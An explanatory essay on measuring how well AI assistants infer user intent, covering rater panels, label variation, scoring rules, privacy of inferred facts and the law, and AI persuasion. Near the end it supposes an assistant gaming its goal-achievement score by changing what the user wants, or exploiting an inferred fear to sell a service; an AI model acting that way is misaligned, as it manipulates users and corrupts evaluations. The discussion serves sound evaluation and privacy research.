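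Different kinds of rater may also understand the same words differently. To "table" a proposal means to put it up for discussion in Britain and to set it aside in the United States, so a panel of Americans could unanimously misread a British user. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. When judging intent, the evaluator should usually count the judgment of people who use words as the user does. Jury learning, one technique in the survey, predicts how individual raters would vote and lets the evaluator choose the make-up of the jury. But matching raters to users by age, gender or race may not help much with less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, because these characteristics don't consistently explain how people label such tasks.

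Finally, a request may have several reasonable readings. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. A majority vote makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but less sense for deciding whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone is asked if everything is OK. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

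Requests to assistants produce the same kind of variation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when people disagreed about which of two replies was better, the replies often answered different, valid interpretations of an underspecified prompt. People also disagreed about length, format and whether the model should have refused. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that after the same exchange, a user might reasonably correct the assistant, add a detail or accept the reply.

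More context can reduce the number of reasonable readings, but not always to one. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the context is too limited to infer what the speaker intends, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. The document might show whether "clean up" means proofreading, but it is less likely to show how formal the text must become to count as "more professional", which the user may not have decided.

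An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Asking the same rater twice reveals inconsistency, and giving raters the missing document shows how much disagreement its absence caused. Recruiting a second panel shows whether the answer depends on who is asked. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to come from the request itself.

### Two reliable panels with different answers

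The choice of panel of raters can change how good a model looks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model rate 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had already scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows the range of correlations across these four qualities.

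| Ratings compared | With the experts' average | With the crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| The experts' average | – | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One panel member, with the rest of the same panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

A developer would conclude that the model was a fairly good judge of summaries if they had only the experts' ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd workers' ratings. A stronger model would not have changed the second conclusion. As Narayanan increased the model's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd workers stayed at about 0.05 or below.

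The crowd workers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The panel's average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83 for the crowd workers and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 means no random error. Both panels would therefore have passed a reliability check.

The experts and the crowd workers did differ in how much their ratings depended on which system had written the summary. Narayanan calculated that the system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% in the crowd workers', which is no more than chance would produce. The source article explained another 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd workers' ratings. Most of what the crowd workers agreed about therefore remains unexplained, but their agreement didn't help show which system wrote better summaries.

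Expertise may not explain the gap, because the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and tested only one dataset and one family of models.

These ratings also concern the quality of summaries, so the gap may be a different size when raters judge what a user meant. Raters choosing between "refund" and "exchange" have less room to apply different standards than raters scoring coherence. For both tasks, a claim of agreement with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

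The check on variation also applies here. An evaluator could collect requests from users who have separately said what they wanted, and see whether a panel's labels differ between users who wanted typos fixed and users who wanted a rewrite. In the report example, the labels would not differ, because the raters saw the same sentence from every user.

### Votes that conceal what raters think

Even a well-chosen panel can mislead an evaluator if each member has to pick a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating of an item is reasonable. Most rating tasks still use forced choice, in which raters select one option. The alternative is to ask raters for a response set, which includes every option they consider reasonable.

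Suppose ten people read each of three requests and say whether the user wants a rewrite or only the typos fixed.

| | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider only a rewrite reasonable | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Consider only fixing typos reasonable | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Consider both reasonable | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Forced-choice votes for a rewrite | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Forced-choice votes for fixing typos | 2 | 2 | 2 |
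| Would accept fixing typos | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The votes are identical, but an assistant that fixes only the typos would satisfy two raters on request A and all ten on request B. The votes can't reveal this because they combine two quantities:

share voting "rewrite" = share accepting only a rewrite + f × share accepting both

Of the people who accept both, f is the proportion who choose "rewrite" when they have to pick. The sum is 0.8 + 0 for request A, 0.8 × 1 for request B, and 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 for request C. All three equal 0.8, so an evaluator who knows only the total can't work out the numbers that produced it.

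Raters also make mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models a forced-choice vote in three stages. A rater has a set of answers they would accept after careful thought, lapses of attention may alter that set, and the rater then picks one answer from the altered set. Carelessness and indeterminacy can therefore produce the same split vote. Adding an "either" option removes the problem of forced choice, as long as raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable.

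Forced choice matters most when developers use the votes to select a judge, a language model that will rate other models' outputs in place of people. Suppose two candidates label request B. The first marks both readings as reasonable, as all ten raters do, but picks "fix typos" when it has to choose. The second marks only a rewrite as reasonable and picks that. A developer comparing forced choices would select the second because it matches the majority label. That judge would then penalise assistants for fixing only the typos, which all ten raters would have accepted.

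Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They found that the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though a typical loss would be smaller. Their experiments concerned judging models' outputs, so the effect on tests of intent inference could be larger or smaller.

Response sets still show only which readings outside raters would accept, and a user may have wanted something that no rater thought of. They also depend on how generous raters are, since a rater who ticks every option can't be wrong. A developer could limit the extra work by collecting response sets for a sample of requests and checking how often raters who gave a single answer would have accepted another.

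### Scoring an ambiguous request

An evaluator who knows that a request has more than one reasonable reading can score an assistant's response in several ways. The table applies three of them to the 100 users who ask an assistant to clean up a report, of whom 60 want the typos fixed and 40 want a rewrite. It assumes that raters consider both readings reasonable, though most choose "rewrite" when they must pick one. In the last column, an assistant gets 1 point for doing what the user wanted, 0 for doing the other thing and 0.7 for asking which one the user wants.

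| Assistant | Matches the majority label | Acts on a reasonable reading | Points, with credit for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewrites | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Always fixes typos | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Always asks | 0 | – | 70 |

Scoring against the majority label again favours the assistant that is wrong for most users. Accepting any reasonable reading works well for deciding whether an assistant was at fault, but poorly for comparing two competent assistants, because both can get full marks even if one serves far more users. The evaluator also needs a cutoff for which readings count as reasonable. If one rater in ten thinks "clean up" could mean deleting old comments, the evaluator has to decide whether an assistant that deletes them passes.

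Giving credit for a clarifying question rewards an assistant for recognising that a request is ambiguous, but full credit would make asking the best response to every request. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an assistant does best to ask whenever its most likely reading has a probability below the credit. With a credit of 0.7, it should ask about the report if it knows the 60/40 split, but not about "Translate this report into French", where it can be almost certain what the user means. This rule discourages needless questions without anyone having to label which requests are ambiguous.

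The right credit for asking a question depends on how much trouble questions and mistakes cause the user. In the earlier example with unequal harms, the best policy was to proofread without asking, so a credit of 0.7 would be too generous. An evaluator should also check that the question is useful. The answer to "Would you like me to rewrite it or just fix the typos?" would show what the user wants, while the answer to "Can you tell me more?" might not.

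### Scoring probabilities

An evaluator can learn more by asking the model how likely each reading is, then comparing its answer with the distribution of raters' labels instead of a single label. Plank recommends this kind of scoring alongside ordinary accuracy, because two models with the same top answer may differ greatly in confidence.

One way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the model's probability that the user wants typos fixed, the score is:

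(p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the user did want typos fixed and 0 if they wanted a rewrite. A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better. If a share q of users want typos fixed and the model gives the same forecast for all of them, its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The score rewards honest forecasts because the model can reduce only the (p − q)² term on the right-hand side, which falls to zero when the model forecasts the true share. The other term, q(1 − q), is the error that remains because users who sent the same message wanted different things.

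With q = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24. A model that has learned the raters' belief would forecast 0.2, with an expected error of 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40. The table also shows the expected errors for other forecasts, and for outcomes taken from raters' labels, only 20% of which are "fix typos".

| Forecast that the user wants typos fixed | Expected error, scored against users | Expected error, scored against raters |
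|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The raters' forecast of 0.2 is the best in the table when scored against raters, but when scored against users it is much worse than an even guess and no better than being certain that everyone wants typos fixed. An evaluator measuring intent therefore needs the distribution among users.

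A distribution from a small panel is also imprecise. If 80% of all possible raters would choose "rewrite", a panel of ten would give it seven or nine votes, instead of eight, nearly half the time. Plank notes that researchers still have to find the right balance between labelling more items and getting more labels for each.

A model that sees the report can reduce the remaining error of 0.24 by making different forecasts for different users. Suppose half the users upload reports full of typos, and 90% of them want the typos fixed. The other half upload clean but badly organised reports, and 30% of them want the typos fixed, so the overall share is still 60%. A model that forecasts 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second has an expected error of 0.15. The evaluator can see this improvement only by scoring forecasts against what individual users wanted.

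### Separating goals from wording

All these scores require labels from raters or reports from users. Some researchers have tried to avoid both by testing whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) assume that a model that understands a request should respond in the same way when only the wording changes, and differently when the goal changes. For example, a traveller who asks for the fastest way to Terminal B should get the same help as one who asks for a shortcut there.

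Their method divides the variation in a model's answers into three shares. Suppose a model estimates delivery times to a near address and a far one, with each question worded two ways. Its answers average 28 and 32 minutes for the near address, and 56 and 64 minutes for the far one.

| Source of variation | Variance in this example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change of goal (averages of 30 and 60 minutes) | 225 | 90% |
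| Change of wording (4 for the near address, 16 for the far one) | 10 on average | 4% |
| Repeated answers to the same question (assumed) | 15 | 6% |

Ideally, goals explain a large share of the variation in answers and wording explains a small share. The right size for the remaining share depends on the task, since some requests, such as "Tell me a random joke", should get varied answers.

To run the test, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for a numerical estimate, on subjects such as transport, health and personal finance. They made 12 versions of each question by changing its details, and reworded each version by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. They then gave ten wordings of each version to five Llama and Gemma models and asked for 25 answers to each wording, collecting about 1.8 million answers. Changes of goal accounted for about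 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% for the other three. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. All five models are small or old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

The method still relies partly on human judgment. GPT-4.1 filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and people checked that the rest mostly preserved it. But deciding whether two sentences ask for the same thing is usually easier than deciding what their author wanted.

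A bigger limitation is that Kunievsky and Evans define intent by the answers a request calls for, which may not match the user's goal. Changing the income in a tax question changes the correct answer, but the user's purpose may be the same. Under their definition, asking for a 1 or a 0 to predict a coin toss has the same intent as asking for a 1 or a 0 to indicate whether a randomly drawn number is positive, because both requests call for an even split of answers. The people asking would probably say they wanted to know different things.

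Wording can also be evidence about what someone wants. A user who writes in a hurry may prefer a short reply, and a model that notices this will look overly sensitive to wording. But Kunievsky and Evans have a reasonable concern that wording often reflects dialect or education. A model whose answers change with it may serve some groups worse than others.

### Coherence between predictions and inferences

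*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model's predictions of what someone will do fit its inferences about what that person was thinking. They should fit if the model reasons about people in the way inverse planning describes, whether or not either resembles the answers people give.

In a test by Muchovej and colleagues, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the character may be wrong about what is inside. GPT-4o predicted the character's choice for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes. In separate questions, it was given the choice and had to infer the beliefs, the likes or both. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should have inferred if its own predictions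 were right, and compared this with its actual inferences. In a more lenient check, they fed the inferred beliefs and likes back to the model and tested only whether it then predicted the choice the character had made.

GPT-4o's predictions looked human-like at first, matching a model of rational human choice better than any simpler alternative did. But that model chose the nearby box 85% of the time, which made the task fairly easy. The researchers then moved the same problem to a film festival, with one screening in 5 minutes and another in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. A single understanding of people should have produced nearly the same pattern in both. Its inferences about beliefs carried over better (0.78), but those about likes hardly did (0.18).

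GPT-4o also fell short on both checks of whether its predictions and inferences were consistent with each other. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the two were unrelated. That may be too strong, because an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4o passed the lenient check 81% to 89% of the time in the film setting. Some of those passes could be luck, since many combinations of beliefs and likes lead to the same choice. Both versions of the study tested only GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models may do much better.

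### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass either kind of test and still misunderstand users. If the delivery model in the example doubled all its estimates, every variance would be four times as large and the three shares would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans say that they measure consistency, not correctness. Their example is a model trained on economic data from 2020 that answers questions about 2023 with the same outdated figures, however the user phrases the questions.

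The coherence test deliberately allows for this. Muchovej and colleagues imagine a character who goes to the later screening, believing it is a romance, and a model that infers that the character likes action films. That inference would be odd, but it would count as consistent if the model also predicted that an action fan with the same belief would go to the later screening.

The same could happen with the report. Suppose an assistant believes that 80% of users want a rewrite, and that people who want a rewrite and people who want proofreading are equally likely to write "clean up". By Bayes' rule, it should then believe there is an 80% chance that a user who writes "clean up" wants a rewrite. It could reach the same figure for "tidy up" and "polish", and a different one for "translate". Its beliefs would be coherent and its responses stable, but it would rewrite the report for everyone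 and be wrong for 60 users in 100. Its answers alone could not reveal this mistake, which is about what users want.

If an assistant reads two equivalent messages in incompatible ways, at least one reading must be wrong for a user who has a single definite goal. An assistant that does this for 20% of the pairs in a test must misread at least 10% of all the messages in the test, and a developer can learn that without asking anyone what they meant. To find out which readings were wrong, or whether the other 80% of pairs were read correctly, the developer still has to ask users or see what happened to them.

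## Inferring what users did not choose to reveal

Asking users what they meant can confirm that an assistant's inference was right, but not that the assistant should have made it. Suppose a user asks for a week of alcohol-free recipes and the assistant correctly infers that she is pregnant. Another user making the same request might be recovering from alcoholism or be Muslim. Outside raters who saw only the request would probably write "wants recipes without alcohol", so a score based on their labels wouldn't reward the assistant for inferring more. But if the score were based on users' own accounts, the assistant could get full marks for inferring something they had kept to themselves.

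Much depends on what the assistant does with the inference:

- It makes the inference when it starts to treat pregnancy as likely. Nobody else may ever know.
- It stores the inference if it writes "pregnant" into its memory, where the note can affect later conversations and other people may find it.
- It acts on the inference by leaving out recipes with unpasteurised cheese, or by steering her towards baby products.
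- It voices the inference by congratulating her, or by mentioning the pregnancy in a message to someone else.

An assistant can act on a guess without storing or voicing it. If it guesses that a user is pregnant, she might be glad of recipes without soft cheese but horrified to see "Congratulations!" on a tablet she shares with her family.

### What machines can infer about people

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) was an early comparison of people and machines as judges of personality. It used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A program predicted their scores from their Facebook likes. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with users' own answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgments. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research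 finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the program needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The comparison somewhat favoured the program, because it had been trained on other volunteers' answers to the long questionnaire, while friends could express their judgments through only ten questions.

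Language models made this kind of inference possible without a specially trained program. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as age, location and income. GPT-4 did best, matching the reference answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time. The clues could be as slight as a commuter's complaint, in one invented example, about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

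But the reference answers came from the researchers, who had read the same comments and could also see which forum each one came from and search the web for hard cases. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with outside raters, and it couldn't have shown that GPT-4 was better than they were. It was clearer that the models took less effort, since they cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took far less time.

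In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) checked a model's inferences against what people reported about themselves. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves directly, and asked an open model to infer personal attributes from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

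These averages give larger groups more weight, which hides some bad failures. The model classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and got the age group wrong for everyone aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as associating technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. People who fit the stereotypes lose privacy, and others may get advice or advertising meant for someone else.

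Models can also re-identify people by connecting anonymous accounts to real people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. After the researchers removed the identifying details, AI agents correctly named 226 of the users and wrongly named 25. People who never hid their identities are probably easier to find than people who try to hide them. In a test on anonymised interviews with scientists, the agents appeared to identify 9 of 33, though the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

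Lermen and colleagues say the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but needed minutes for work that could take a person hours. The evidence that language models infer private facts quickly is much stronger than the evidence that they do it better than a careful person. That may change as models improve. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models generally infer attributes more accurately than smaller ones from the same family.

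### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging such cases by contextual integrity, the theory that information remains subject to the norms of the setting it came from. Patients, for example, expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to their employer. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts this theory with simply dividing information into public and private. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

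An assistant can tell a friend who is cooking dinner that the user doesn't want alcohol, because the friend needs to know and the user would expect it. Telling the user's employer about her pregnancy would break the norms for sharing personal information, even if she had told the assistant herself. It is harder to say how these norms apply to facts the assistant has inferred, since the user never shared them. An assistant should treat inferred facts at least as carefully as confided ones, because otherwise it could avoid the norms by guessing instead of asking. Even that may be too lenient, because someone who confides a fact has agreed to the assistant knowing it.

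Users don't object to all such inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and most were more curious than upset. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of the accurate ones were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters.

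Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company running the assistant, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on it. Among inferences that participants found intrusive, comfort averaged 3.17 for the unsurprising ones and 1.74 for the surprising ones. The study was small, and people willing to upload their chat histories may worry less about privacy than most.

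### Testing what assistants pass on

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested contextual integrity in *CIMemories*. They gave an assistant about 147 facts about each of ten invented people and asked it to write messages for tasks such as applying for a bank loan. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The completeness score is the share of necessary facts that the assistant passed on. The violation score is the share of facts that it revealed at least once, across five attempts at each task, where it should have withheld them.

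GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but also shared the fewest necessary facts, 44%. Qwen-3 32B shared 57.6% and had a violation score of 69.1%. GPT-5 shared nearly as many, 56.6%, with a violation score of 25.1%, so the two scores don't have to rise together. These models are all old by late 2026, but the finding that small risks accumulate over tasks and repeated attempts is more lasting. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and repeated attempts then raised it to 25.1%.

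GPT-5 labeled what was appropriate while playing three people, with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which leaves out most of the difficult judgments. GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested.

An assistant can also give away a fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories of invented users that included records of something sensitive, such as pregnancy, gout or debt. The assistants then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model read each reply and guessed what was sensitive about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted how often the model named the same attribute when the assistant's memory didn't contain the records from its rate of correct guesses when it did. These are the results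 when they told the assistants not to overshare.

| Assistant | Stated the attribute | Reader's first guess was right, after the correction | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 94.8% |

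A request for non-alcoholic drinks was among the clues to both pregnancy and Islam. In the first two columns, a leak means that at least one of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The reader also had instructions to look for private attributes, so a hotel clerk would probably notice less.

The instruction not to overshare reduced correct first guesses about GPT-6.1 Sol's users from 35.8% to 21.0%, while task completion barely changed. When Huang and colleagues also removed the names of conditions from the memory but left details such as a list of medical supplies, the rate fell only to 20.6%.

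Notes that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 cases in which no single conversation contains the secret. For example, one conversation might give the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. The researchers tested six memory systems, using the same small model to write the answers. Depending on the memory system, the answers stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although the task never required it.

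With one of these memory systems, the model received every piece of the secret each time but stated the connection in only 13.9% of cases. An evaluator who checks only the answers would miss most of the cases in which the secret was available. The model completed at most a fifth of the tasks with any of the systems, so these rates may not apply to leading assistants.

Training an assistant to be more helpful could make it less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model trained this way may bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS*, a test of how assistants use stored preferences, found that models that follow preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong.

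### European law on inferences

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That includes an assistant's guesses about a user. Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive subjects, including health and religion. Organisations need explicit consent or another justification listed in the article to process such data.

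The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's rules on sensitive data broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it held that they cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the rules apply even if the revealed information is wrong. A stored note that a user is "probably pregnant" would therefore likely count as health data even if she isn't. The GDPR also requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose requires, so an unnecessary inference is a problem even when accurate.

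These protections may be weaker in practice, because people can hardly challenge an inference they don't know about. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law overlooks the risks of inferred data. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that negotiations were continuing.

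The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces and voices. Three sets of obligations apply from different dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are exposed to an emotion recognition system | 2 August 2026 |
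| Requirements for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July 2026 postponed it, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. The definition doesn't cover an assistant that infers a user's mood only from typed words, because the meaning of a sentence isn't biometric data. It may cover an assistant that also analyses the user's tone of voice.

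Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act exempts an inference because a person could have made it too.

### Whether human agreement protects privacy

Scoring against outside raters does give some protection, since a model gets no credit for finding private facts that they couldn't.

But a test that gives no credit for inferring private facts doesn't remove an assistant's ability to infer them. Staab and colleagues, Zaman and Garimella, and Lermen and colleagues all used general-purpose models, which could do this without special training. An assistant could match the raters on every question and still record in its memory that a user is pregnant, because the test scores only its answers.

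Raters also infer private things themselves. If the user adds that she can't drink until March and asks which cheeses are safe, most raters will guess that she is pregnant. An assistant that says she is pregnant will get full credit, even if the message is going to her employer. The reference answers in Staab and colleagues' study were all human inferences of this kind. Much of the danger comes from how little time and money these inferences take, so an assistant no better than a skilled investigator could still expose thousands of people whom no investigator would have had time to look for.

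Collecting the labels also intrudes on users' privacy, because somebody has to read their messages. Staab and colleagues did all the labelling themselves instead of sending people's comments to contract workers.

### What accurate inference is good for

Capping credit at human accuracy would also discourage inferences that users need. Suppose someone asks for a painkiller and mentions two symptoms that together suggest an emergency. If most raters miss the connection, an assistant that notices it and tells the user to call a doctor will score worse than one that just recommends a painkiller.

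Accurate inference matters most to people who can't easily explain themselves, such as someone who has lost some speech after a stroke or is writing in a second language. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent was less successful with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If raters misread the same users, a cap would leave developers little reason to close that gap. Unconscious patients can't explain themselves at all, so it matters that the models predicted people's resuscitation choices better than their partners did. These studies show a need for accuracy, but they didn't test whether users would welcome an assistant that inferred more about them.

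An assistant can often help without inferring what a user has kept private. It can ask "Are there any other ingredients you avoid?" whether the user is pregnant, Muslim or in recovery, and let them decide how much to explain. A note that a recipe contains unpasteurised cheese is useful to a pregnant user and reveals nothing about her. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest asking a hotel whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning the medicine that will go in it. If a reply might still reveal something sensitive, they say, the assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it.

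### A cap or a separate score

An evaluator can leave accuracy uncapped and score separately whether the task needed an inference and whether the assistant had permission to use it as it did.

| What the assistant does | With a cap at human agreement | With a separate privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that a user wants only typos fixed, when most raters expect a rewrite | No credit | Full credit, since nothing private is involved |
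| Warns a user about dangerous symptoms that raters missed | No credit | Full credit, since the user needs the warning |
| Tells a colleague that the user is pregnant, as raters had also guessed | Full credit | Penalty for telling the colleague |
| Gives suitable recipes but stores a guess about the user's religion | Full credit | Penalty, if the evaluator inspects the memory |

The evaluator should report separate scores for privacy and helpfulness, as Huang et al. and Mireshghallah et al. do. A combined score would let an assistant make up for leaks by being useful elsewhere, while a privacy score alone would favour an assistant that never says anything.

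Someone still has to judge what is needed and what is permitted, and need is easier to judge. Huang and colleagues paired users' constraints with tasks and had three models judge, for each of 660 pairs, whether the reply had to satisfy the constraint. The models agreed on 94.5% of the pairs, and the researchers checked the other 36.

Raters' judgments are a better reference answer for permission than for intent, because permission depends partly on social norms. Raters' opinions have no bearing on whether a user is pregnant, but what people generally accept helps determine whether it is acceptable to tell her colleagues. Individuals still differ, as Monteiro and colleagues' participants did, and some users would be happy for everyone to know. Raters' judgments could therefore set a default that the user is free to change. Molinaro and colleagues add that workers need limits on what their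 managers can see, because a detailed record of someone's goals could also be used to monitor them.

To produce a separate score, the evaluator can inspect an assistant's memory and compare its replies with and without the private records. These checks would miss an inference that affected neither the memory nor the replies, though such an inference would do the user little harm until the assistant used it.

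## Influencing users through what is known of their wants

An assistant can use an accurate inference against a user without storing it or telling anyone. Suppose it infers that someone who wants help with a report is afraid of their manager. It can edit the report with that in mind or use that fear to sell them an expensive editing service.

An assistant can also raise its score for goal achievement by changing what the user wants. For example, if someone needs a rewrite, it might convince them that fixing the typos is enough.

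### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers people facts and reasons they can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, a guilt trip wrongs someone even if it fails, and may also leave them worse off if it works.

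Using personal knowledge about a user isn't manipulative in itself. An assistant that knows a user is short of money can help by mentioning the price first. The assistant would be manipulating that user if it invented a deadline to make them panic.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. One idea is that manipulation is hidden, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 paper on AI manipulation, includes this in its definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples of manipulation that the victim can plainly see. For instance, Irving might try to get Tonya to choose one option over another by nagging her or making it clear that he will sulk if she refuses.

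Another account, that manipulation bypasses reason, doesn't fit a politician who insincerely quotes scripture to religious voters, because the politician relies on them to reason from it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that a third account, which it describes as the most influential, also fails. This account holds that manipulation is trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion, such as by making them more afraid than the facts warrant.

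The dispute matters most when an assistant says only true things, and so would pass a test for lies, but chooses them to favour one option.

### How much personal information adds

The best-known evidence that personal information makes an AI more persuasive is an experiment in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024). The experiment paired Americans with either another person or GPT-4 for a short written debate and randomly assigned the topic and sides. In half of the conditions, one debater could see the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

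The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than in debates between people who didn't have it. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time. In the earlier version, with 820 people, GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.3%, which could be due to chance. This suggests that the information helped, but finding a clear effect with it and an unclear one without it doesn't directly test the difference between the two.

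*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation added little. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. The researchers personalised conversations by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, by training models on conversations labelled with personal details, or by training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

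| What changed | Extra persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
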